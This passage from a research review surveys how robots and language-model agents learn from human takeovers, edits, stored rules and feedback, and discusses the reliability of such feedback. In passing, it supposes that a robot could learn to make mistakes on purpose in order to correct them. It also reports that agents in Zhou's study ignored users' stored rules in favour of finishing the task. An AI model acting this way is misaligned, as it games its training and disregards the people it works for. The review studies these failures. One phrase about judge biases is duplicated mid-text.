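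The OLAF experiments compared several ways of dealing with these moments. In this part of the study, a doctoral student with robotics experience took over whenever the robot was failing. The averages cover the same four simulated tasks as before:

| Method | What it does with the robot's actions before a takeover | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Copies them like everything else | 81.3% |
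| HG-DAgger | Ignores them and learns only from the person's actions | 79.5% |
| IWR | Copies them, but gives them less weight | 86.5% |
| Sirius | Plays down the last moments before the takeover | 87.4% |
| OLAF | Corrects the last moments using the person's words | 86.0% |
| OLAF and Sirius | Corrects the last moments and plays them down | 88.3% |

Giving more weight to the person's actions than to the robot's improved results by about five points. Learning from the person's actions alone was slightly worse than copying everything, perhaps because the robot's recordings contain long stretches where it did well. The last four methods performed similarly, so written corrections seem to add little once a person can take over.

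*Yell At Your Robot* uses the same delay by saving the two seconds before each interruption together with the words that followed, so the high-level policy may learn to issue the correction a little earlier than the person did. Earlier correction matters most for irreversible mistakes. In the trail-mix task, the time to correct the robot was before the nuts landed on the table, and the operators sometimes corrected its angle in advance.

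Operators also make mistakes while recording demonstrations, so Shi and colleagues gave them two foot pedals, one for a new instruction and one for a correction. A program could then remove whatever came just before a correction. Without this step, they argue, a robot might learn to make mistakes on purpose so that it could correct them. Their test of the filtering was inconclusive. A simpler policy packed one item in 25% of trials when trained on the filtered recordings and 10% when trained on all of them, but it packed two items in 0% of trials with filtering and 5% without. Each percentage is based on 20 trials, so the differences amount to three trials for one item and one trial for two items.

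They also noticed that operators and robots tend to fail in different situations, so a demonstration in which a person recovers from their own mistake may not help the robot recover from its mistakes. The researchers therefore ran the robot, watched where it went wrong, and then recorded the corrections they wished they could have given.

There is little direct evidence on how much an operator's skill matters. Only four of the 12 people who tried LILAC had controlled a robot remotely before, and all 12 had one practice session per method. The group still did better with spoken corrections than without, which suggests that speech can help beginners, although LILAC also required the joystick.

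Operator fatigue is even less well documented. The experiments on these systems don't report how an operator's corrections change over a long session, but BEE's results indicate how much work some methods require. In snack hanging, 70 practice attempts of 30 to 60 seconds each add up to 35 to 70 minutes of robot movement. The operator was in control for 17.0% of that time with BEE (about 6 to 12 minutes) and 62.1% with RLT (about 22 to 43 minutes). Two older methods that trained a policy from scratch kept the operator in control for over 90% of the time and never succeeded. Even with BEE, the operator had to take over for 65.3% of the movements in cloth aligning, and someone had to watch the rest.

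Different people may also correct the same mistake in different ways. If one operator moves the gripper around the left side of a bottle and another goes around the right, a robot that averages the two will drive straight into the bottle. BEE would relax its limit in that direction because the corrections vary, which should help. But its correction model describes each dimension with a single bell curve, so the correction it predicts as most likely would still be the middle. Zhao and colleagues leave training with several operators to future work.

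Spoken corrections can conflict too. When LILAC's users said "rotate" or "tilt", some meant the direction from their own point of view and others from the robot's, so the same word could mean opposite movements. Pointing at the object might resolve some of these cases. There can also be more than one reasonable instruction. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a scoop is hovering near a food container, and the right correction could be "tilt the scoop down" or "go a bit higher". They reduced the confusion by showing the high-level policy several images from the previous few seconds, since what the robot has just done often determines which instruction makes sense.

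## Edits, examples and corrections kept in memory

Editing an agent's draft shows it how the result should look, much as taking over a robot shows it how to move. Most people edit a draft because they need the document, so the developer doesn't have to pay for the demonstration. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit can serve as several kinds of training data. Suppose an agent drafts a long email and the user cuts it to three sentences. A model can learn to imitate the short email through supervised fine-tuning. It can also learn from a preference pair in which the short email is preferred to the draft. Or it can learn through reinforcement learning, with the amount of editing as a penalty to reduce.

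Which of these works best depends on the user. If she was in a hurry and fixed only the worst sentence, imitation would teach the model a mediocre email, but the pair would still be right that her version beats the draft. Misra and colleagues' analysis assumes that people edit towards what they want at consistent rates:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)},$$

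where q(y′ | x, y) is the chance that the user changes y into y′, and π* is the ideal policy for that user. If the ideal policy would write the short email four times as often as the long one, the user should shorten the long email four times as often as she would lengthen the short one.

Developers can't know in advance which method suits their users, so Misra and colleagues train a version of the model with each method and choose between the versions during use. The system favours the version that has needed the least editing so far, but also gives some preference to versions it has rarely tried. In two writing tasks with simulated users, this did better than learning from any one kind of feedback.

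The usual measure of editing is *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens someone must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. It measures effort better than importance. Adding "not" to a sentence is a one-token edit that can reverse its meaning, while turning a sound paragraph into bullet points may require changing a hundred tokens.

### Guessing the preference behind an edit

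Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, leave the model's weights alone. In their framework, PRELUDE, the agent describes in words the preference behind a user's edits and adds the description to later prompts. Their algorithm for doing this, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. The user asks for a summary of a document.
2. CIPHER finds the five most similar documents it has handled before and the preference it stored with each.
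3. A language model condenses the five preferences into one short description, such as "bullet points, brief".
4. The agent writes the summary with that description in its prompt.
5. The user edits the summary or leaves it alone.
6. If the user changed a lot, the language model compares the two versions and infers a preference that explains the changes. If the user changed little, CIPHER keeps the description it has just used, because a model asked to explain an empty edit would conclude that the user has no preferences.
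7. CIPHER stores the preference with the document, ready for the next request.

GPT-4 played a user whose taste depended on the kind of document. It wanted Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points and news articles as playful stories for young children, for example. The agent had to work out the difference itself, because nobody told it which kind of document it had. The table gives the average edit distance per document over 200 documents, calculated from the published totals:

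| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One preference, inferred from the first five edits | 326 | 123 |
| One preference, inferred from all edits so far | 290 | 134 |
| CIPHER with five memories | 165 | 50 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

Learning a single preference for all documents made the summaries worse than learning nothing. "Use bullet points" suited a Wikipedia page but not a children's story, so an agent that followed it everywhere gave the user more to undo. CIPHER reduced the damage by looking up what the user had wanted for similar documents. It could still go wrong when a Wikipedia page and a news article looked alike because they covered the same subject. For summaries, 76% of the memories it retrieved came from the right kind of document.

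Two figures in the email results are hard to reconcile. In a version that retrieved one memory and used it unchanged, only 26% of memories came from the right kind of document, about what random choice among four kinds would give. Yet the preference the agent used matched the right kind 43.5% of the time. The fall in email editing is therefore better established than the explanation for it.

CIPHER's summaries still needed five times as much editing as those written with the true preference. Gao and colleagues found that the most common problem was an incomplete inference. For instance, the agent would infer that the user liked a concise style but miss that they wanted the text to address the reader as "you". In a small test with people, three participants edited CIPHER's summaries about twice as much as those written with the true preference. The participants were also acting out a preference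 the researchers had given them.

### Learning from a few written examples

CIPHER has to put a preference into words, and some preferences are easier to show. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, developed DITTO, which trains a model on fewer than ten examples of a person's writing. Plain fine-tuning on so few texts tends to overfit. DITTO gets more out of them by assuming that the person's text is better than anything the model writes:

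1. The model trains briefly on the examples with supervised fine-tuning.
2. It writes several answers of its own to the same prompts.
3. The system pairs each example with these answers and marks the example as better. Four examples with ten answers each give 40 pairs.
4. The model trains on the pairs with DPO, then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare the person's text with the model's newest answers, and 20% compare it with answers from earlier rounds. The other 10% compare two of the model's own answers from different rounds and label the later one as better, on the assumption that the model is improving.

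In the user study, 16 people, many of them doctoral students, wrote four emails each. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they typically changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails on new subjects without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO, running on the small model Mistral 7B, won 68.8% of its comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the participant's examples in its prompt 51.6%, and GPT-4 with instructions the participants wrote and refined themselves 46.9%. The participants apparently found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and its successors may be better at picking up a style from examples in the prompt.

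DITTO did much better when the model wrote fresh answers in each round. In a separate test on emails and blog posts, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the model's answers came from the start of training, which is further evidence for on-policy data. One of the researchers also labelled 500 preference pairs to see how many it would take to match their own four examples. All 500 weren't enough, though this result comes from a single person.

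The trained models lost some of their other skills. When asked for a program, they often replied that they did not know how to write code. DITTO made its changes in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the model, so Shaikh and colleagues could restore the lost skills by switching the adapter off for requests unrelated to the user's writing.

Teaching computers by example is a much older idea than language models. Shaikh and colleagues trace it to *programming by demonstration*, including Eager, a 1991 program that automated repetitive tasks after watching someone do them. An agent that operates a computer could learn the same way from a recording of clicks and keystrokes. A recording is harder to interpret than an edited email, because many of its steps are incidental. Someone filing an expense claim may open the wrong folder, answer a message and use a menu that will have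 moved by next month, and an agent that copied every step would fail. The tests of DITTO covered only writing, so they don't show whether a handful of such recordings would be enough to teach an agent.

### Rules that the agent checks

As Zhou and colleagues' test of Mem0 showed, agents often break a correction even when it is stored. To separate failures of retrieval from failures of obedience, the researchers gave six models the same corrections in different forms. The table shows how often the agents complied:

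| What the agent had | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No stored rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Every rule, written in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus checks on whether the agent had followed them | 70.1% |

The agents still broke nearly half the rules when given exactly the right ones. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then ignored it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Better retrieval can't fix that, so Zhou and colleagues' own system, TellOnce, adds checks. It turns a correction into a rule with a stated scope and exceptions, and where possible writes a test that runs on the agent's actions or its reply. To validate the test, the system generates cases that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate call to a language model labels them without seeing the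 intended answers. TellOnce activates the test only if the labels match those answers and the test gives the expected result every time. On ClawArena, a benchmark for agents, GPT-5.6 Sol broke simulated users' preferences in 93.0% of checks with Mem0 and 39.2% with TellOnce.

Many corrections don't contain a rule to store. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 messages from SWE-chat in which developers corrected an agent or clarified a request. In 135 of them, the developer pointed out a problem without saying what they wanted instead. The LiveAsset system therefore reads each correction together with the agent's result before it and the revised result after it. The agent's changes, and whether the user complained again, help to show what the correction meant.

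In their example, a user wants a script for a review of a hair styler. She asks how the product helps on busy mornings, and the agent adds that it dries and styles in one step. She wants to keep that point but objects to a claim about how much time she saves, because she has never timed it. LiveAsset stores what it has learned as an *intent* with three parts:

- An explanation of what the user wants and why, such as that personal claims in a review should reflect her real experience.
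- Requirements that a program can check, such as leaving a placeholder where a time is unknown.
- Facts she has supplied, such as that she hasn't timed the styler, with her own words as support.

Later corrections add to or revise the intent, but earlier requirements stay in place unless the user contradicts them. When a new request arrives, LiveAsset selects intents from similar situations and gives them to the agent. Before the agent's reply reaches the user, a checker marks each requirement and fact as met, unmet or not applicable. If the new script claims "I save 10 min", the checker sends it back with the reason and a list of what to preserve. The cycle ends when nothing is unmet or when a revision meets no more requirements than the previous version.

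The explanation would help with the bullet-point rule. If LiveAsset had recorded that the user wants bullet points when she takes notes, the checker could mark the rule as not applicable to a children's story.

Liu and colleagues compared LiveAsset with several other ways of reusing the same conversations. On π-Bench, a set of research and reporting tasks, the agent repeated the original request, and the score is the share of the user's known requirements that it fulfilled. PAST-Bench and SkillEvolBench used new but related tasks. Each cell gives the result for GPT-6 Luna, then for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash:

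| What the agent had | Same task again (π-Bench) | Related tasks (PAST-Bench) | Related tasks (SkillEvolBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier | 0.218 / 0.321 | 0.641 / 0.601 | 0.815 / 0.824 |
| The full earlier conversations | 0.801 / 0.827 | 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.857 / 0.870 |
| A written skill | 0.554 / 0.713 | 0.836 / 0.841 | 0.854 / 0.867 |
| Mem0 | 0.607 / 0.530 | 0.898 / 0.821 | 0.832 / 0.861 |
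| TellOnce | 0.738 / 0.806 | 0.749 / 0.803 | 0.806 / 0.858 |
| LiveAsset | 0.925 / 0.921 | 0.956 / 0.866 | 0.861 / 0.884 |

LiveAsset was clearly the best at repeating a task, but the test was generous because the same criteria guided both the simulated users' corrections and the scoring. On new tasks, its closest rival was pasting the full earlier conversations into the prompt. This method beat LiveAsset by nine points on PAST-Bench with DeepSeek, though the paper leaves this method out when marking the best results in bold. It also completed more tasks on a shopping and travel benchmark with both DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna. LiveAsset used about 30% fewer tokens per task than the full conversations with GPT-6 Luna, but about a third more with DeepSeek.

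TellOnce won in its creators' tests but did worse than Mem0 on PAST-Bench, so the ranking of these systems evidently depends on who sets the test. The results from switching off parts of LiveAsset may be more useful. With GPT-6 Luna, removing the explanations lowered the π-Bench score from 0.925 to 0.788, while removing the checker lowered it only to 0.883, so the reasons behind a correction seem worth storing along with the rule.

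### Whether models use corrections at all

A correction, whether stored or given in the current conversation, is useful only if the model can act on it. The π-Bench results suggest that recent models can, since GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 0.218 to 0.801 when it could read the earlier conversations. Smaller models can be much worse at this. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, olympiad maths problems and a teacher that commented on its attempts. They measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer after each comment, and saw no clear improvement as the conversation went on.

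Children are thought to learn how to learn from other people, a process that psychologists call *social meta-learning*. Cook and colleagues tried to train the same ability into a language model. A "student" model has up to four turns to solve a problem. The teacher, another language model, has something the student can't see, such as the correct answer or the results of running the student's code, and uses it to guide the student. A conversation earns a reward only if the student reaches a valid solution. The student attempts each problem in eight separate conversations, and the advantage of conversation k is

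$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

where r holds the eight rewards. If two conversations earn 1 and six earn 0, the successful ones have an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes whatever the student did in the two successful conversations more likely, including how it responded to the teacher.

After training on 2,000 maths problems, the student's first attempts were about as good as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer in one turn. It then did increasingly better than that model as the conversation continued, up to ten turns, although it had never trained on more than four. The one-turn model had four times as many attempts at each problem in training, so the difference isn't just due to more practice.

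The transfer to programming is more convincing, because in maths a student could earn rewards by coaxing the answer out of the teacher. In programming, the teacher knew only some test cases and the results of running the student's code on them. The student trained on maths did no better than the untrained model on its first attempt at a program, but improved more with feedback. Training on programming also helped with maths. Some skill in using feedback apparently carried over between the subjects.

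The training also helped, though less, when users revealed a problem bit by bit. The untrained model solved 92.0% of a set of maths problems stated in full, but 62.7% when the same information arrived over several turns. Social meta-learning raised the multi-turn score to 69.9%, closing about a quarter of the gap. Training on single turns raised it only to 63.7%.

The student was slow to learn to ask questions, so Cook and colleagues added an earlier training stage that replaced some of its wrong attempts with useful questions, written with access to the teacher's private information. After this stage, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification when a problem was incomplete, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

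All the teachers here were language models working on problems with checkable answers. Real users give vaguer feedback and may change their minds about the goal. Cook and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

### Memory or weights

Storing a correction is faster than training on it. TellOnce can apply a new rule a turn or two later, while DITTO needed 15 minutes to train on seven examples and Cursor's update cycle takes five hours. When OpenClaw-RL learned from one user at a time, it needed about as many sessions as the memory systems did. But a memory keeps using tokens after the correction is stored. With GPT-6 Luna, LiveAsset added about 52,000 tokens to each task, a third more than the agent used on its own.

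A user can delete a single stored rule and keep the rest, but removing one thing that an adapter like DITTO's has learned means switching off the whole adapter. Gao and colleagues say that users should be able to withdraw consent to learning from their edits at any time. A developer can honour this by deleting a memory, but would probably have to retrain a shared model that had learned from the edits. Separate memories aren't necessarily private, though. LiveAsset keeps quotations from the user's messages, which anyone with access to the store can read.

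Old and new rules can contradict each other whether they are kept in memory or in weights, but a memory at least gives the system access to both. TellOnce puts the user's current instructions ahead of stored rules and removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it, so a preference she has dropped without saying so stays in force. In one of LiveAsset's tests, an organisation had replaced its label for notes. The stored intent recorded that the old label was out of date, and the agent used the new one. Weights keep no such record. A model trained on the bullet-point edits and the children's stories may learn to tell the two situations apart if it sees enough of both, but nobody can inspect the weights to check which rule it will follow.

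Training corrections into a model's weights avoids the need to retrieve them, but retrieval seems to be a smaller problem than getting the agent to follow what it retrieves, at least when the memory is small. On two of LiveAsset's benchmarks, Mem0 was the most likely to rank the right conversation first, yet the agent using it met fewer of the user's requirements than the agent using LiveAsset. It is therefore better to keep personal preferences and facts that may change as text, and to check whether the agent has followed them. The ability to use a correction is a better candidate for the weights, since it applies to every user and a written rule can't supply it.

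## How reliable user feedback is, and what its errors do over time

A reaction can mislead an agent whether the system stores it, scores it or trains on its words. Suppose a hotel guest asks a booking agent to move his stay from Friday to Saturday. What he says next could be misleading for several reasons:

| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| The guest is mistaken | "No, I asked for Sunday." He had typed Saturday. |
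| He can't see the outcome | "Perfect, thanks." The change never reached the hotel's system. |
| He is being polite | "Thanks for trying, I'll ring them myself." |
| He wants something peculiar to him | "Leave the price off the confirmation." The trip is a present. |
| The system misreads him | "Great, another fee" goes into the log as praise. |

A system that was better at interpreting text would catch the sarcasm and probably recognize when the guest was just ending the conversation politely. It couldn't tell from "Perfect, thanks" that the change had failed, because the guest means it, so it would have to check the booking. His slip about Sunday is easy to spot by looking back at his request. The instruction about the price is correct, but it applies only to him.

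Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If random errors flip 10% of +1 and −1 labels, the average score of a good answer falls from 1 to 0.8 and that of a bad answer rises from −1 to −0.8. Training still favours the good answer, but more slowly. Errors from politeness and uninformed approval don't average out, because they nearly always record a failure as a success, so collecting more of this feedback reinforces the error.

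### Feedback that applies to everyone

A shared model should learn that a recipe left out the baking powder, but not that one user is vegan. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to separate these two kinds of feedback in real conversations. They had one model extract complaints and corrections from chat logs, then asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each would improve the answer for anyone else asking the same question. Feedback counted as general if it pointed out factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information, but not if it was a matter of taste, such as "make it shorter", or depended on the user's own situation.

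Gemini classified 47.9% of the feedback as general rather than personal. A person who reviewed 165 of its labels agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. On this evidence, if a developer trained one model on every complaint, about half of those complaints would be personal wishes.

The share is approximate. The model that extracted the feedback probably counted some ordinary new questions as feedback, and Gemini would have put most of those in the personal group. Gemini also classified each complaint separately, so its labels don't show when many users share a preference. If eight users in ten ask for a shorter answer, the default answer is too long, even though each request on its own looks like a matter of taste.

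### Whether the content of feedback helps

Researchers disagree about whether giving a model the wording of a complaint produces better answers than a fresh attempt. Liu and colleagues, who labelled feedback in the LMSYS and WildChat conversations, took requests that had led to a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice, once given only the original request and once also given the old answer and the user's complaint. A reward model then compared the two answers.

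On the LMSYS conversations, the answer written with the user's complaint in view won 48% of the time when the reward model could also see the complaint, and 19% when it couldn't. On WildChat it won 44% and 9%. The lower figures make sense because if a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe looks like an odd reply to the first message alone. The 48% and 44% are harder to explain, because the reward model was given the complaint and still didn't favor the answer that took it into account.

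Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. They tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are real requests about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the results:

| Model and source of the conversations | MT-Bench, answers from scratch | MT-Bench, answers using feedback | WildBench, answers from scratch | WildBench, answers using feedback |
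|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the feedback raised MT-Bench scores in three cases out of four and lowered WildBench scores in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows them less closely. Their training data fits this explanation, because each example paired the user's first request with an answer that also satisfied the user's second message. This taught the model to add things the user had not yet asked for.

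They also expected requests that had drawn complaints to be better for training than random ones, because they show where a model fails. The evidence for this is weak. With answers written from scratch, such requests beat random ones on MT-Bench for Vicuna but not for Mistral. That makes two cases out of four, although the paper reports three, and on WildBench random requests did better every time.

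Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They took difficult coding, maths and logic questions with good answers and had Gemini 3 Flash plant one error in each answer. It reversed a cause and its effect, removed an essential detail, swapped one name for another or inverted a logical condition. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users loses its condition and deletes every user. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the brief complaint a user might make. A model then revised the faulty answer with or without the complaint, and a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the revision had fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints they had classed as general.

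| Data | Model that revised the answer | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(The paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B on planted errors, but its tables and the gain it reports match the figures here.)

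Vague complaints helped too. On planted errors, a full correction raised the small model's success rate by about 32 points, compared with 17 for a remark that only identified the problem and 10 for a bare "Wrong" or "Nope". The large model gained roughly 9, 6 and 3 points. But in one breakdown, a bare "Wrong" lowered the large model's success at undoing a reversed cause and effect from 84.8% to 79.6%.

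The planted errors are good evidence that a correct complaint contains information a model can use. People who checked 64 of the altered answers agreed that 92.2% were wrong, so undoing the change improved the answer. But unlike real users, the simulated user was always right.

The results on real complaints are weaker evidence because the study counted a new answer as a success if a checker who had read the user's complaint decided that the answer dealt with it. A model that has seen the complaint has an advantage on that test, whether or not the complaint was justified. In the earlier Canberra example, a revision that changed the answer to "Sydney" could pass.

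The checker was also unreliable on this data. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. If the checker and the annotators each labelled 70% of cases "fixed", they would agree on 58% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean about 68% agreement. The 0.24 is itself uncertain because the annotators judged only 63 real cases. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that models do more of what users ask when they have access to those requests, but it doesn't show how much better the answers became.

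The two studies also used different comparisons. Liu and colleagues didn't remove personal feedback, and their baseline was a completely new answer. In the later study, both versions were revisions of the old answer. A complaint about one fault may well help a model fix that fault without making the whole answer better than a new one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training too, but they tested only revision, so the losses on WildBench are still the more direct evidence about training.

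### Judges that miss the corrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier work underestimated feedback because LLM judges, language models that compare answers in place of a person, are biased against corrected answers. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the conversation before the complaint and two revisions, one made with the feedback and one without. For real complaints, when Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions, the judge preferred the one made without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one made with it in 32.5%, and the rest were ties.

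Such a preference isn't necessarily wrong, since both revisions may have fixed the problem. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed it and the other hadn't. The judge chose the corrected answer this often:

| Data | Revisions by Gemini 3 Flash | Revisions by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 54.6% | 81% |
| Real complaints | 34% | 54% |

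The results on planted errors are more convincing, because an answer that still contained the error should have lost. With real complaints, the judge hadn't seen what the user objected to, and the same checker that agreed poorly with people had selected the cases. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be reasonable opinions about which answer was better.

In a further test, the judge preferred an original answer to the same answer with the error planted at least 96.6% of the time, so it could evidently detect the error when nothing else differed. A model that revises an answer without feedback tends to improve the tone and layout, while one responding to a complaint makes more changes to the content. The judge's mistakes apparently came from giving too much credit for polish. Earlier work reviewed in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that LLM judges also favour longer answers,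 neat formatting, a confident tone and text from closely related models.

longer answers, neat formatting, a confident tone and text from closely related models.

Judges also did worse on errors that they couldn't have found alone. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only one revision had removed the planted error. It chose the right one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed the complaint to do so. If a system uses a model to filter corrections before training, the filter is therefore most likely to reject the corrections that would have taught the model something new.

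The bias isn't universal. In a smaller test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the corrected answer in 95.2% of cases where only that answer had fixed the error. The researchers describe this test as consistent with the rest, but its result suggests that the problem depends heavily on which model writes the revisions. The bias also doesn't fully explain the earlier results, because the reward model behind the 48% result could see the complaint.

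### Lesson precision

These studies measure feedback once. An agent that keeps learning from its users will also attempt tomorrow's tasks with whatever it learned today, so errors can build on each other. A useful measure here is *lesson precision*, the share of the attempts an agent learns from that had truly succeeded. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a the share of successes that the system accepts as lessons and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

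$$\text{lesson precision}=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,f}.$$

A system might accept 60% of successes and 3% of failures. If 30% of 1,000 attempts succeed, it accepts 180 successes and 21 failures, so lesson precision is about 90%. If 5% succeed, it accepts 30 successes and about 29 failures, and precision drops to 51%. The system reads reactions equally well in both cases, but a larger share of the attempts are failures in the second. To get back to 90%, it would have to accept at most about 0.35% of failures.

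An agent that gets worse therefore also learns from less reliable feedback, which can make it worse still. A strong agent is at less risk, because the same system has a precision of over 99% when 90% of the agent's attempts succeed. But even a strong agent often fails on its hardest tasks, where it has the most to learn.

### Learning every night from a simulated shopper

Kongsilp tested what such errors do over weeks and months in 127 runs. Most used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, as a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each day the agent attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated shopper reacted to each one. Each night the system trained an adapter on the attempts that a *judge* had accepted as good and on lessons from recent nights. The agent then took an exam on 50 purchases it had never trained on, scored from 0 to 100.

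The experiments compared five judges. Four of them appear in this table, which gives the average exam score after 14 days, with up to five runs each:

| Who decided what the agent learned | What the judge could see | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | The store's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| The shopper's stated verdict | Whether the simulated shopper had chosen to approve, with no risk of misreading | 41.6 |
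| The agent itself | Its own steps and what it bought | 27.0 |
| The agent itself, with the shopper's words | The same, plus the reaction | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no learning) | Nothing | 14.2 |

Agents that judged their own work learned quickly at first, reaching an average of 55 by day 7, then lost about half of it. Hearing the shopper's words didn't prevent the decline. Kongsilp ran this version five more times, for a year each. These runs peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at an average of 5, with three at 0. A single agent that learned from true outcomes was still at 61. Different adapter designs, including ones meant to protect older learning, slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

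The fifth judge was a separate small model that read the request, what the shopper said and what they did next, but never saw the purchase. It could approve, disapprove or abstain, and it didn't change during a run, so the agent's training couldn't corrupt it. Kongsilp built three versions:

- The first learned from satisfaction labels on real WildChat reactions. It faced a plain-spoken shopper who said "perfect" only when the purchase was completely right. After 14 days its agents averaged 39.7, having learned from at most seven attempts each.
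- The second learned from the labels of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and its training data included sarcasm and polite dissatisfaction. It faced a more realistic shopper who sometimes gave up politely or moved on without comment. Two of its five agents reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.
- The third first asked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. Four of its five agents stood between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of agents that learned from true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0.

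The collapses began with polite farewells from shoppers the agents had failed to help. In one case, the agent had bought nothing, and the shopper left after writing "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The second version gave this message its top score with 92% confidence. Each of the three agents that collapsed had learned from one to three such farewells on the first night. After that, they failed almost every time, and failures made up at least 96% of everything they learned from.

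A few bad examples did so much damage partly because the task was simple. Before training, the agent completed a purchase on only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it completed a purchase on 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. It had mainly learned to press "Buy Now", and a few examples of leaving without buying were enough to undo that. An agent with a more complicated skill might lose it more slowly, or in ways that are harder to notice.

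On 2,622 recorded reactions, the third version mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the second. But it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test wasn't independent, because Kongsilp built the third version after seeing the second one fail, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the farewell above. The third version's advantage in live runs is also less clear than it looks, because when the second version ran with a gentler training schedule, two of five agents collapsed, compared with one of five for the third.

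### Clean lessons that fade

Kongsilp extended the third version's runs to 60 days. The four agents that hadn't collapsed fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failures, so low precision doesn't seem to have caused the decline.

They learned from only about two attempts a day, though, while agents that learned from true outcomes had 20 or 21. The reader accepted only 10–13% of their good attempts, because most satisfied shoppers didn't give a clear verdict. But the scarcity of lessons may not be the full explanation, since the first version's agents had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Repetition may have contributed. The nightly training material held the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at two new lessons a day the agent would have trained on each one for about three weeks, compared with two or three nights at 20 a day. Nobody has tested this.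 It would help to limit an agent that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests.

Over the first 14 days, the share of failures among an agent's lessons predicted its exam score better than the number of lessons did. Across 97 WebShop runs, the rank correlation between that share and the score was −0.81, where −1 would mean that agents with a larger share of failures always scored lower. Without the runs that learned from true outcomes, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, as Kongsilp points out, because an agent that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from.

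Comparing the agents by their first night is fairer, because they all started at about the same level. Of the 20 agents whose lessons came from one of the three readers, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned anything. A developer could reduce this risk by collecting lessons for several days before the first update and checking a sample of them against the true outcomes.

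### When the customer can't see the outcome

In Kongsilp's last experiment, the service-desk customers couldn't see the company's database. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers in τ²-bench, a test that measures success by the final state of that database. The agents, built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days.

Before any training, the third version of the reader approved 34 of 292 conversations, and 20 of those had failed. In retail, it approved 50% of successful conversations and 6% of failed ones. In the airline tasks, it approved 6% of successful conversations and 30% of failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers rarely sound pleased after a refusal. At the larger model's initial success rates, these figures would give a lesson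 precision of about 65% for retail and 6% for airlines.

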